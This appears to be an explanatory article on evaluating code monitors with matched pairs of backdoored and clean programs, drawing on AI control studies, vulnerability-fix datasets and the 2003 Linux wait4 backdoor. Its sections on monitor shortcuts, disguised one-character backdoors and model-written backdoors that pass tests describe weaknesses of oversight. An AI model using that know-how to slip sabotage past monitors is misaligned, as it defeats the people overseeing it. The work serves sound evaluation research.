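# Testing code monitors with matched pairs that differ by one harmful edit

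## What a matched-pair test of a code monitor is

A code monitor is a program that reads source code, or the record of an AI agent's actions on a computer, and judges whether something harmful was done. Most monitors that researchers now test are large language models working from a written prompt. A matched-pair test gives the monitor two versions of the same material, a planted version with one harmful edit and a clean version without it. If the versions differ in nothing else, they form a minimal pair, and a consistent difference in the monitor's judgement can only come from the harm.

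### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A monitor reads one item and returns a suspicion score, a number that rises with the likelihood of harm. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026), the monitors score items from 0 to 100. Whoever runs the monitor picks a threshold. Any item that scores above it is flagged, and a person then looks at it.

The harm in many of these tests is a backdoor, which is code that behaves normally when tested but does something harmful or wrong on an input its author chose, called the trigger. For example, a billing routine might add up every invoice correctly except those for one customer number, which is the trigger. In other tests, the harm is a step that sends data out of the system or an edit that quietly ruins a piece of work.

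Suppose a monitor scores ten programs. The five planted ones get 90, 70, 60, 40 and 20, and the five clean ones get 50, 30, 25, 10 and 5. With the threshold at 45, the monitor flags three of the five planted programs, a catch rate of 60%, and one of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. If the threshold drops to 15, the catch rate rises to 100% and the false-positive rate to 60%. Both rates depend on the threshold, and neither is very informative without the other.

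AUROC is the chance that a random planted item scores above a random clean one, and it needs no threshold. The ten programs allow 25 combinations of one planted and one clean program, and the planted one scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. A value of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the two groups. Only five of the 25 combinations compare a program with its own clean version, while the other twenty compare unrelated programs.

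In practice, evaluators usually set the false-positive rate first, because harmful code is rare. If one change in a thousand is planted, a monitor with a 2% false-positive rate raises about twenty false alarms for each planted change it reviews. Debsarkar and Nahata therefore set their threshold so that the monitor flagged 2% of the honest programs, then counted how many backdoors it caught. They had 99 honest programs, so the two highest-scoring ones determined the threshold, which is little data to base it on.

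### A backdoor one character long

In November 2003, someone apparently broke into a server that held a public copy of the source code of the Linux operating-system kernel and added two lines. The standard short account is *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published ten years later. The added lines were in `wait4`, a function that a program calls to wait for something to happen. They looked like a routine check that would return an error code if a program called `wait4` with a certain odd combination of options and had a user ID of zero.

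User ID zero belongs to "root", the account that may do anything on the machine. A check for it would read `current->uid == 0`, but the intruder's line had `current->uid = 0`. In C, `==` compares two values and `=` assigns one, so any program that called `wait4` with that combination of options became root.

An automatic comparison of files exposed the change before anyone had read the code. Larry McVoy worked at BitMover, the company that exported the kernel's master copy to the public server. In *BK2CVS problem*, a thread on the kernel developers' mailing list, McVoy (2003) explained that a scheduled job compared checksums of the two copies and sent mail when they differed. He posted the two lines that evening. Within half an hour other developers had worked out their purpose, and McVoy admitted that he had missed the single "=". The other developers had a lot of help that a monitor does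 not get, since they were looking at two lines instead of a whole kernel and knew that an intruder might have put them there.

One of them, Chad Kitching, noticed that the error code had no effect, because the next line of the function overwrote it. With a second "=" in place, the two added lines would therefore do nothing. This means the planted file can be paired with either of two clean versions, the original without the two lines or a version that keeps them but has "==". A monitor that flags the planted file and clears the original may have reacted only to two strange new lines in an old function. If it also clears the "==" version, it has told apart two files that differ only by the one-character change that makes the code harmful.

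### How a monitor can catch 90% and ignore the harm

A hypothetical monitor flags every program longer than forty lines and clears the rest, but its testers don't know this. They give it 100 programs with harmful code planted in them, 90 of which are longer than forty lines, and record a catch rate of 90%.

Then they run the monitor on the clean versions. It flags 88 of them, a false-positive rate of 88%, because they are also longer than forty lines. The harmful edit added a few lines to each program, which pushed only two over the limit. The monitor flagged 90 backdoored programs because of their length, and it cannot detect a backdoor.

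The false-positive rate revealed the monitor's flaw here because the testers measured it on clean versions of the planted programs. If they had drawn 100 clean programs from another collection, in which only five ran past forty lines, the same monitor would have looked excellent, with a 90% catch rate and 5% false positives. Length would have served as a shortcut, meaning a feature, other than the harm itself, that distinguishes the harmful programs from the clean ones.

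A pair allows four verdicts. The counts in the last column are those of the line-counting monitor.

| Verdict on the pair | Planted version | Clean version | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | cleared | 2 |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | 88 |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | 10 |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | 0 |

The share of pairs in the top row is the pair-correct rate. Here it is 2%, which reflects the monitor's worth much better than 90% does. Even these two pairs were correct by luck, since the monitor's verdicts on them depended on length. The remaining rows show different kinds of failure. A monitor that mostly flags both versions is responding to something they share, such as a sensitive subject or a messy style. One that mostly clears both misses the harm and raises few alarms. The number of reversed verdicts roughly indicates how many correct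 verdicts are accidents, because a monitor that guesses gets pairs reversed as often as it gets them right.

### Where paired tests come from

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it means two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat". Such a pair proves that the two sounds are distinct in that language.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a general method for testing language-processing systems. They worried that ordinary test sets have gaps that let a system score well for bad reasons. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where the first sentence implies the second, so a system can answer some items correctly just by spotting those words. To build a contrast set, an expert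 takes a test item and makes a small change that alters the correct answer. The system counts as consistent only if it is right on every version. For example, a caption that correctly describes two chow dogs in a picture becomes false when "dogs" is changed to "cats".

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the systems of the day did worse on all ten. A reading-comprehension system fell from 79.9 to 54.2 and got every version right in only 39% of the sets. People taking the same kind of test lost 0.4 points on film reviews and 6.8 points on the worst of four datasets, so the added difficulty of the contrast sets explains only part of the systems' drop. Gardner and colleagues also noted that failing a contrast set proves that a system does not follow the right distinction, but passing cannot prove that it does, because nobody can write out all the nearby variants.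 This limit applies to every paired test since.

When developers fix a vulnerability, they create a natural pair of the vulnerable function and its patched version. The fix is often tiny, such as a larger buffer, a different data type or one more check. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, collected 5,480 such pairs in the PrimeVul dataset. They kept only pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text, and they defined the four verdicts in the table above.

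In the PrimeVul results, the pairs revealed failures that overall accuracy did not. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2, an open code model, classified 97.0% of the functions in the full test set correctly. Fewer than 3% of those functions are vulnerable, so a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would have classified 97.3% correctly. On the pairs, StarCoder2 got both versions right 2.3% of the time and labeled both "not vulnerable" 88.3% of the time. By contrast, GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, flagged both versions as vulnerable in 54% of pairs and got both right in 13%.

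The test is still hard for newer models. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on 200 PrimeVul pairs and found pair-correct rates between 7% and 18%. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses 187 PrimeVul pairs, from 60 software projects, to study how language models weigh the output of other analysis tools.

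Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the models themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, blame tests that present a function without its surrounding code. In one of their examples, a patched function calls `erealloc`, a memory-allocation routine defined elsewhere in the program. The routine stops the program when no memory is left, so running out poses no danger, but someone who sees only the function cannot know this and may reasonably call the patched version unsafe. Even with the surrounding code, the best model they tried reached only 67% accuracy on a set of 2,000 pairs. The objection is still sound, and it applies to monitors too. A pair is a fair test only if the monitor is given enough information to tell whether the harm is present.

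A vulnerability is normally an accident, but a backdoor is deliberate, and its author may make it look like ordinary code, as the Linux intruder did. Results on vulnerable functions therefore apply only partly to backdoors. A separate field, AI control, has built pairs for the deliberate case. It studies how to use a capable AI model safely even if that model tries to cause harm. The field's main safeguard is a monitor, which Debsarkar and Nahata describe as a weaker model, trusted by the developers, that reads each output of the stronger, untrusted model and flags suspicious ones for a person to audit.

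To test the safeguard, researchers have the untrusted model write solutions to programming problems, some with a backdoor that the tests don't catch, and count how many the monitor flags. They also compare monitors on fixed collections that pair an honest solution to each problem with a backdoored one. In the most common collection, competitive programmers wrote the honest solutions and eight language models wrote most of the backdoored ones. A backdoor is labeled as working if the program's output on the trigger differs from an honest solution's, without any check that the problem allows the trigger as an input. Debsarkar and Nahata added that check. They call a trigger that the problem statement rules out an illegal trigger. Any output is acceptable on such an input, so a different output doesn't show that the backdoor works. Of the 172 backdoored programs in the standard test set, 17 had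 only an illegal trigger.

These pairs are matched much more loosely than PrimeVul's, let alone the Linux file with its one missing character. The two programs solve the same problem, but different authors wrote them from scratch, so they differ in layout and naming as well as in the backdoor. A monitor can tell such programs apart without detecting anything harmful. Debsarkar and Nahata showed this with a simple word-counting classifier, which outscored most of the monitors they compared it with.

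Matched pairs can be used to test whether a code monitor's suspicion score changes when only the harmful edit is added, and how detection depends on the subtlety of that edit. For example, a monitor may flag every line that uploads a password file but give the two lines from 2003 the same score with "=" as with "==".

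## Making the planted and clean versions

The 2003 kernel file came with a clean version because the intruder altered one copy and left the master copy alone. Evaluators usually have to produce one or both versions themselves, and their method determines what differs between the two besides the harmful edit.

### Editing a program or writing it twice

The most direct method is to take a working program and have a person or a model change a few lines to make it harmful. The two versions then share an author, a structure and variable names. The alternative is to write an honest program and a harmful one from scratch for the same task. These programs share the task, and the author if one person or model writes both, but little else.

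Debsarkar and Nahata tried both methods with Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, on programming-competition problems. In the edit variant, Sonnet 5 received its own honest solution and added a backdoor to it. In the independent variant, it wrote the backdoored solution from the problem statement alone. They then removed the comments and scored how similar the text of the two programs in each pair was, with 1 meaning identical. They did the same for the original pairs of human-written honest programs and model-written backdoored ones.

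| Pairs | Mean similarity | Pairs above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.606 | 3.4% |
| Sonnet 5 edits its own solution | 0.928 | 64.2% |
| Sonnet 5 writes from the problem alone | 0.659 | 3.4% |

All their main results use the separately written pairs, which are less similar than the edited ones. They wanted to know why a word-counting classifier did so well on the original pairs, and they suspected that it was recognizing the two kinds of author. To test this, they had to give both programs in a pair the same author while changing as little else as possible. Using edited pairs would also have raised the similarity from 0.606 to 0.928, so either change could have caused a drop in the classifier's score. The separately written pairs have a similarity of 0.659, close to that of the original pairs, which rules out higher similarity as the cause. The classifier did score lower on edited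 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.625 on 427 of them and 0.750 on 623 separately written pairs, although the two sets do not cover the same problems.

Testing the effect of a single edit requires the near-copies. At a similarity of 0.659, about a third of the text differs. If a monitor scores the planted program 30 points higher, the difference may come from the backdoor or from a clumsy loop that the clean program lacks, and the pair doesn't show which. Two programs written from scratch also have no single edit between them that a tester could rate for subtlety or replace with a harmless one.

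Evaluators still need to check edited pairs for unrelated changes. In about 36% of Sonnet 5's pairs, the two versions had a similarity of 0.95 or less. A few added lines can account for that in a short competition program, but a model may also rename a variable or tidy a loop. The evaluator can find such changes by comparing the two versions line by line, then undo them or drop the pair.

A model can generate programs easily, but most of its backdoors fail. When Debsarkar and Nahata took one separately written attempt per problem, 14 of 623 backdoors worked. They then allowed up to 13 tries per problem, generated 11,565 programs and got a working backdoor for 99 problems, or one usable pair for every 117 programs. The choice of trigger was a common reason for failure. In 52% of the attempts that passed a problem's public tests, Sonnet 5 had named one of those test inputs as the trigger, but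 passing the tests meant that the program handled that input correctly.

Retrying also changes which problems stay in the set, since some are much easier to backdoor than others. The catch rate therefore describes only the problems on which an attack succeeded, which may not be typical. A monitor can't use this selection to tell which version in a pair is planted, because both solve the same problem.

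### Code before and after a security fix

A security fix, like those in PrimeVul, provides a matched pair without anyone having to plant a flaw. Programmers record each change to a project as a commit, and *Trusting the Tool* uses the commit to link the vulnerable function to its patched version. Both versions come from the same project and do the same job, and the commit shows where the fault was. *Learning to Focus* (2025) trains a model to pick out the part of a function that deserves attention, using the changed lines in 6,443 pairs as labels.

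These pairs are plentiful. Cichoń and Dmitruk used four public collections with between 435 and 1,146 pairs each, and pooled another 5,705 pairs from three sources, including 2,541 that they extracted from commits themselves. The one hand-assembled collection they used has only 33 pairs.

The method's weakness is that a commit often does more than fix the vulnerability. Ding and colleagues describe programmers who repair one function and, in the same commit, adjust the functions that call it, add error messages elsewhere or change the spacing. Most earlier datasets labeled every function that such a commit touched as vulnerable. In four datasets with automatic labels, only 25% to 60% of the functions marked vulnerable were actually vulnerable. Ding and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 from VulnPatchPairs, one of the collections that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, and found that 36% were.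 BigVul, another large dataset, contained functions that were identical before and after a commit but carried opposite labels, so a monitor could get such a pair right only by chance.

Checking labels by hand solves most of this but limits the size of the dataset. SVEN, a manually labeled dataset, was 94% correct in the same kind of sample but has only 803 vulnerable functions. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues wrote two automatic rules that come close to this accuracy. One accepts a function if it is the only one the commit changed, and 86% of its labels were correct. The other relies on the expert description in the public vulnerability database, and 92% of its labels were correct.

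A correctly labeled pair can still include changes unrelated to the fault. PrimeVul, for example, requires the two versions to share only 80% of their text. The patched function may also still be unsafe. To identify patched functions that may need another inspection, *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) measures how similar the two versions are in 3,789 PrimeVul pairs.

The harm in these pairs is real, but rarely the kind a saboteur would choose. In 106 of the 187 pairs in *Trusting the Tool*, the fault is one of three memory errors: writing outside a buffer, reading outside it, or using a pointer that points nowhere. Bug-fix histories contain few examples of code that steals data or waits for a trigger, so testing monitors on those harms requires planted pairs.

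### Adding harm compared with removing it

A planted pair is made by adding harm to clean code, while a pair from a security fix starts with harmful code and removes the harm. The two kinds of pair differ systematically in length, not only in the direction of the edit.

Many vulnerabilities consist of a missing check, which the fix adds. In the data of Cichoń and Dmitruk, the patched function is the longer one in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that calls the shorter function vulnerable is right that often from length alone. A planted backdoor tends to make the harmful version longer, because it usually needs extra code, such as a condition that checks for the trigger. A monitor whose score rises with the amount of code would therefore do well on planted pairs and badly on pairs made from fixes, without detecting harm in either.

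Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained simple classifiers on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads. A classifier succeeded on a pair if it scored the vulnerable function above its patched version. On 564 pairs whose functions differed in length by less than 5%, the median classifier succeeded 78% of the time, so length cannot explain all of its success. On the 125 pairs in which the fix had removed code, it succeeded only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. It had apparently learned to recognize added repairs. A detector developed on security fixes may therefore fail on planted code, where the added code is harmful, so evaluators should test it on planted pairs before they rely on it.

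An attacker may sabotage code by adding a hidden condition or by deleting a permission check. In a test set with both kinds of sabotage, the harmful version is sometimes the longer of the pair and sometimes the shorter, so length is a less useful clue. The two clean versions of the 2003 kernel file also differ in this way: one is two lines shorter than the planted file, and the other is longer by one character.

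### Paying people to insert bugs

Before models could reliably insert harmful edits into code, people did it by hand. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI called this "tampering" and used the results to train and test CriticGPT, a model that writes code reviews. The contractors came from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, whose members reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

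After inserting each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation of it, as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing AI reviewer on the altered code three times and was supposed to keep the bug only if the reviewer missed it at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for the research team and AI reviewers to find.

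Most other methods don't provide a written explanation of the bug. With the explanation, people who later rated the reviews knew exactly which bug to look for, and they agreed with one another more often than when they rated reviews without such a reference. Testers can use a similar description to check whether a monitor that gave a high suspicion score also gave the right reason.

McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with what they called human-detected bugs, which were errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, but less natural. This comparison is weak evidence about inserted and natural bugs in general, because the inserted set favored bugs that an AI reviewer had missed, while the detected set contained only bugs that a person had already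 caught, so it is unsurprising that these were easier. Neither set includes natural bugs that nobody noticed.

The difference still affected CriticGPT, whose training data consisted mostly of inserted bugs. It did relatively better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom inserted. The same could happen to any monitor tuned on one group's idea of a bug. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, so that they would look more like a model's own mistakes. Debsarkar and Nahata's edit variant is similar, but they prompted a model instead of training one.

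In a smaller experiment, McAleese and colleagues used naturally occurring errors instead of asking someone to add a bug. They sampled ChatGPT's answers to hard competition problems repeatedly until they had one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running either. The two programs in these pairs differ in many ways besides the error, as separately written pairs do.

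### Turning older benchmarks into pairs

Some existing test collections already contain half of what a pair needs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) assembled pairs from three of them to study whether language models can judge if a program matches its description. The pairs cover more than 700 tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program.

QuixBugs needed the least work because it already provides a program with a known defect and a corrected version for each of its algorithm problems. Jin and Chen used these as the matched pairs, but had to add labels for the type of bug and its symptom, since QuixBugs does not always supply them in the same form as the other collections. For HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, other researchers had already published buggy versions with such labels.

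MBPP, another set of Python tasks, came with only correct solutions, so Jin and Chen took buggy versions from an existing collection. Some of these were fragments, which they completed with the rest of the correct solution, keeping the function's name and parameters. The completed function is identical to the correct one after the point where the fragment ends, but the intended bug may not be its only problem. For example, if the fragment stores its answer in `total` and the added code returns `result`, the program crashes because of the mismatch. A reviewer who notices the mismatch then gets credit for the intended bug without having found it.

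Pairing buggy programs with correct ones exposed errors that the buggy programs alone would have hidden. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for a plain yes or no on the HumanEval programs, it accepted only 2.4% of the buggy ones but also rejected 26.2% of the correct ones.

All the bugs in these pairs are ordinary mistakes in short functions. They have no trigger or purpose, so they can test whether a reviewer notices a wrong operator but are little help in testing whether it would catch data theft or deliberate sabotage. The tasks have also been public for years, so a model may remember the correct solution.

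### Planting a function in real software

Short functions don't resemble the programs people install. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, used real open-source software instead, including a web server, a server that assigns network addresses and a remote login program. They added a backdoor to the source code by hand and compiled the modified code into an executable, the machine code a computer runs. An AI agent then received only the executable and some analysis tools, and had to decide whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, name the function it was in.

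The harmful change can be tiny. One of the backdoors took seven lines in software with hundreds or thousands of functions. To get a matched pair, the evaluator compiles the unmodified source with the same compiler and settings. Even then, the executables may differ in more than the planted lines, because a small change in the source can alter how the compiler merges functions and reorders instructions. The benchmark includes clean executables, but Grabowski and colleagues scored them as separate tasks rather than as halves of pairs. The agents reported a backdoor or other nonexistent problem in these clean executables 28% of the time.

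Real software also contains harmless code that resembles harmful code, which invented examples often lack. Claude Opus 4.6 found the seven-line backdoor and saw that it ran a system command, but dismissed it as part of the program's legitimate script-running feature. A test on a small artificial program would be very unlikely to produce this mistake.

Grabowski and colleagues say they did not try hard to disguise their backdoors and expected a skilled analyst to find them fairly easily. In one case, the planted function's name was still visible in the executable, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the word "debug" in it as a reason for suspicion. Making the backdoors by hand also keeps the set small. Quesma, the company behind the benchmark, lists 33 tasks for 26 models on its results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*

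The models may also have read the original source code during training, which would let them recognize a program and rely on memory instead of analysis. In a matched pair, the planted function could then stand out as unfamiliar, while the clean version would match what the model remembers. DAPLab avoided relying on existing programs in *SRE-Bench*, its test of how well agents analyze executables, by having experts write 19 new private ones. This took more than 5,000 hours, or over 260 hours per program.

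The table compares the methods. The entries for cost are rough, since few of these projects report hours or prices.

| Method | What differs within a pair | Realism | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a clean program | The harmful edit and any incidental rewriting | As good as the starting program; the harm is artificial | Low with a model, though attempts may fail | Changes beyond the harm |
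| Write both versions separately | Almost everything except the task | Believable whole programs; the harm is artificial | Low per program, but many failed attempts | Style or layout reveals the planted version |
| Use code before and after a security fix | The repair and whatever else the commit changed | Real code and real harm, nearly always accidental | Low with automatic labels, high with manual ones | Wrong labels; the clean version is usually longer |
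| Pay people to insert bugs | The inserted bug | Real model-written code; bugs unlike a model's own | High, because it takes skilled labor | Contractors favor certain kinds of bug |
| Pair up an older benchmark | A known defect, sometimes with a join between two sources | Short exercises with ordinary mistakes | Low | Faulty joins; models may remember the solutions |
| Plant a function in real software | The planted code and its side effects in compilation | Real programs; backdoors simpler than a determined attacker's | High, because experts work by hand | Models may recognize the public source |

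## Checking that the harm is real and the clean version is clean

Each pair has two labels, which mark the planted version as harmful and the clean version as harmless. Either label can be wrong, whichever method produced the pair. A monitor that clears a broken backdoor then loses credit for a correct verdict, and so does one that flags a real fault in the supposedly clean version. Evaluators can guard against this with four checks:

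1. Both versions pass the ordinary tests.
2. The trigger is an input that the task allows.
3. On the trigger, the planted version gives a wrong result and the clean version a right one.
4. A reviewer could judge the harm from the material that the monitor receives.

### Passing the ordinary tests

Both versions have to pass the project's own tests. If the version with the harmful edit fails, the tests have already caught it without a monitor, and if the clean version fails, the pair compares two faulty programs.

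A loose comparison of outputs can mark an incorrect program as correct. The APPS backdoor dataset, the collection of honest and backdoored programs that most control researchers use, records whether each program passes its tests. When Debsarkar and Nahata reran the 172 backdoored programs in the standard test set, seven printed a wrong whole number on a public test. One printed 47610330 instead of 47610390. The dataset's own check had missed these errors because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by a small enough fraction of their size, which makes sense for decimals but not for exact counts.

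The software that runs the tests must also treat both versions alike. Some programs in the dataset call `fractions.gcd`, which Python 3.9 removed, so they crash on a current installation for a reason unrelated to harm. If these crashes are more common in one group, removing the affected programs creates a new difference between the honest and backdoored programs. Debsarkar and Nahata therefore put every program through the same test runner. Its results matched the dataset's pass labels on about 96% of the 1,444 problems they analyzed, and it never passed a solution that the dataset labeled as failing.

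### A trigger that the task rules out

Suppose a task gives two whole numbers, N and M, and asks how many ways there are to choose M books from a shelf of N. Under the task's rules, M is never greater than N. A model submits a program with a hidden special case that prints 999 whenever M is greater than N, and the model gives N = 5, M = 7 as the trigger. An honest program prints 0 on that input. The outputs differ, so the backdoor works under the dataset's definition.

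However, honest programs can also disagree on this input. One programmer multiplies M factors together, starting from N and counting down. With seven factors, one of them is zero, so the program prints 0. Another programmer saves time by using the smaller of M and N − M, since choosing M books is the same as leaving N − M behind. Here the smaller number is −2, so the loop never runs and the program prints its starting value, 1. Both programs are correct on every input the task allows. The task defines no right answer for choosing seven books out of five, so none of the three outputs is wrong. If a different output were enough to prove a backdoor, each honest program would count as a backdoored version of the other.

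Whether a trigger is legal depends on which inputs the code can receive. A competition task specifies its allowed inputs, but real software often has to handle whatever people send, including malformed input that attackers send on purpose. The combination of options that triggered the 2003 kernel backdoor was odd, but it was a legal trigger because any program could pass it to `wait4`.

Debsarkar and Nahata checked triggers with an input validator for each problem, a program that tests whether an input has the right layout and respects every range and guarantee in the problem statement. Claude models wrote the validators from the statements alone, without seeing any trigger, and each validator accepts all the stored test inputs for its problem. A validator could still be too strict about a kind of input that the stored tests don't include. In the standard test set, though, every trigger that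 the validators rejected plainly broke the problem statement's rules. For example, some had a value out of range or a string of the wrong length, and one contained a reducible fraction where the problem promised lowest terms.

### Finding the right answer on the trigger

Even with a legal trigger, the evaluator needs to know the right answer. The looser definition compares the backdoored program with a single honest solution, which may be wrong on an unusual input. Debsarkar and Nahata instead used the majority answer from up to ten human solutions, with at least two in agreement. Six of Claude Sonnet 5's backdoored programs gave this answer on their own triggers, most of them once stray whitespace was ignored, so they did no harm there.

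A bad trigger doesn't prove that the program is harmless, because the flaw may also affect other inputs. When a backdoor's trigger wasn't a legal input or didn't produce a wrong answer, Debsarkar and Nahata changed one or two numbers in the trigger or in a public test input and tried up to 40 variants that the validator accepted. If the program gave a wrong answer on any of them, they counted the backdoor as real. Four programs in the standard test set passed this way. This short search could have missed flaws, so the true number of broken backdoors may be lower than the number in the table.

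| Backdoored programs | Checked | Real | Only an illegal trigger | Right answer on the trigger | Failed a public test | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 172 | 141 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Older models, 99 problems | 99 | 85 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5, same 99 problems | 99 | 59 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the standard test set, 24 of the 172 programs failed a check. Each undecided program either failed a public test only because of how it formatted a number or was for a problem with several correct answers.

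The 99 problems are the ones where Sonnet 5 had produced a working backdoor under the looser definition. The checks removed 14 of the older models' backdoors on these problems and 40 of Sonnet 5's, leaving 54 problems where both backdoors were real. Many of Sonnet 5's backdoors probably failed because the prompt asked for a wrong answer on an input of its choice without saying that the input must obey the task's constraints. Leaving the broken backdoors in would have made Sonnet 5's attacks look much harder to catch than they are. Sonnet 5's success rate of 14 in 623 single attempts predates these checks, so fewer than 14 of those attempts may have produced real backdoors.

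Scores from a Sonnet 5 monitor that was not shown the triggers give some independent support for the rejections. Its median suspicion score was 5 for Sonnet 5's rejected backdoors and 68 for the others. But it also scored twelve of the older models' programs that had only an illegal trigger, and five of those got 60 or more. A special case that no permitted input can reach may still look like sabotage, and a reviewer would be right to ask what it is for. It is better to leave such a program out of the test, since neither "planted" nor "clean" describes it well.

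### Faults in the clean version

Evaluators also need to look for faults in the honest code. Lohrbeer (2025) described doing so in *Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring*, a short talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Refactoring means rewriting code without changing what it does. An honest AI agent received a program with its unit tests, which are small automatic checks, and refactored it. Lohrbeer accepted the result only if it passed the original tests and differed from the original code, because the models sometimes returned the code unchanged. An attacking agent also refactored the program, but inserted a backdoor and wrote a secret unit test to prove it. Lohrbeer counted the backdoor if the original and refactored programs gave different results on the secret test.

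Some of the honest code received a high suspicion score, and Lohrbeer also found it suspicious when he read it. He then built a monitor that tried to write a secret test for each honest program. It succeeded for 41% of them, so those supposedly honest programs met the study's own definition of a backdoor.

The honest agent did not necessarily sabotage the two in five programs that met the definition, because the definition counts any difference in behavior. A programmer who tidies a function can easily change its result for an empty list by accident. Lohrbeer had not yet examined what kinds of difference the secret tests exposed, and he argued that only an actual vulnerability should count as a backdoor. The work was also at an early stage, with only 60 samples. Even if all 60 were honest programs, the margin of error would run from roughly 29% to 53%. He planned to extend the set to more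 than 200.

Even the low end of that range would be a serious problem for a paired test. If a monitor flags a supposedly clean program that has changed behavior it was meant to preserve, the test records a false alarm, even though the monitor may have found a real fault. Evaluators should therefore run the same searches for failing inputs on both versions, with equal effort, and repair or remove any pair whose clean version fails. They should screen honest agent runs in the same way.

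In a minimal pair, a fault in the shared code appears in both versions, so it gives the monitor no reason to score one above the other. But it can still lead the monitor to flag both, and the pair then counts as a failure. The monitor's written reason is worth checking here too.

A single failing input proves that a program has a fault, but no amount of testing can prove that it is clean, because an untested input may still fail. The same problem affects functions that vulnerability datasets label as safe. BigVul, for example, labels a function safe if a security fix changed its file but not the function itself. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that developers later reported some functions with this label as vulnerable.

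### Wrong labels in vulnerability data

Croft and colleagues audited only the "vulnerable" labels, because nobody can confirm that a function is safe. They drew 70 functions from each of four datasets, read the commits behind them and judged whether the changed lines were related to the reported vulnerability. In the three datasets of real code, 20% to 71% of the sampled labels were wrong. The fourth dataset, Juliet, had no errors, because its makers generated each example from a known type of flaw.

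The causes included commits that did not fix any vulnerability and the untidy commits that Ding and colleagues also described. D2A, the worst of the four, relied on warnings from an automatic code scanner. More than 97% of the warnings in D2A came from the scanner's least reliable class.

Risse, Liu and Böhme repeated the audit with 100 functions from each of three datasets in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024). Two security researchers independently read all 300 functions, which took more than 150 hours. The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit confirmed.

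| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% |
| BigVul | 54% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | not audited | 65% |
| D2A | 29% | not audited |
| Juliet (generated code) | 100% | not audited |

The two audits disagree most about Devign, partly because they defined a correct label differently. According to Risse and colleagues, the earlier audit could accept a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable function. They accepted only the function that contained the fault, reasoning that repairing it would also make the caller safe. A label error rate therefore means little without a rule for locating the harm. Planted pairs mostly avoid this problem because the evaluator knows which lines the edit changed.

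A more recent audit, *R+R* (Yadav, 2025), found similar results. Of the samples it checked from the ten most hazardous categories of weakness, 56% had wrong labels, 44% were incomplete, and only 31% were both accurate and complete.

A wrong label can produce a pair in which neither version is more harmful than the other. One security commit that Croft and colleagues found only replaced a number with a named constant of the same value. The function behaves identically before and after the change, so a monitor can get the pair right only by chance, as with BigVul's identical functions.

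### Running both versions

The best check is to run the code. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, built a dataset of this kind from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds automatically generated inputs to open-source programs and reports the ones that cause crashes. They rebuilt the vulnerable and fixed versions for each report, and kept the case only if the recorded input crashed the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. The dataset has 6,138 cases from 311 projects, and each case includes both versions and the crashing input.

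Through this process, Mei and colleagues also identified 1,519 false reports in the original records, including crashes that did not occur reliably and fixes credited to the wrong commit. In one case, OSS-Fuzz had listed a change to a README file, which contains only documentation, as the repair of a memory error. The real repair came nearly two years later. In more than 300 other cases that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed, the newest version of the program still crashed. A pair built from one of those records would have had a vulnerability in its "clean" version.

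Running the code has limits as a check too, because a program can stop crashing while the fault remains. For instance, a change to the test setup may prevent the input from reaching the faulty code. Mei and colleagues read a sample of cases and estimated that 89.4% of the commits they identified as fixes were correct. Most of the rest had only suppressed the crash, which leaves the fault in the supposedly clean version. They also did not require the reproduced crash to match the original in type and location, so some cases may involve a different fault from the reported one.

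The method also covers only harm that makes a program crash. Stealing data or deleting a permission check usually doesn't crash a program, so an evaluator has to observe something else, such as what each version sends over the network or which users it lets in.

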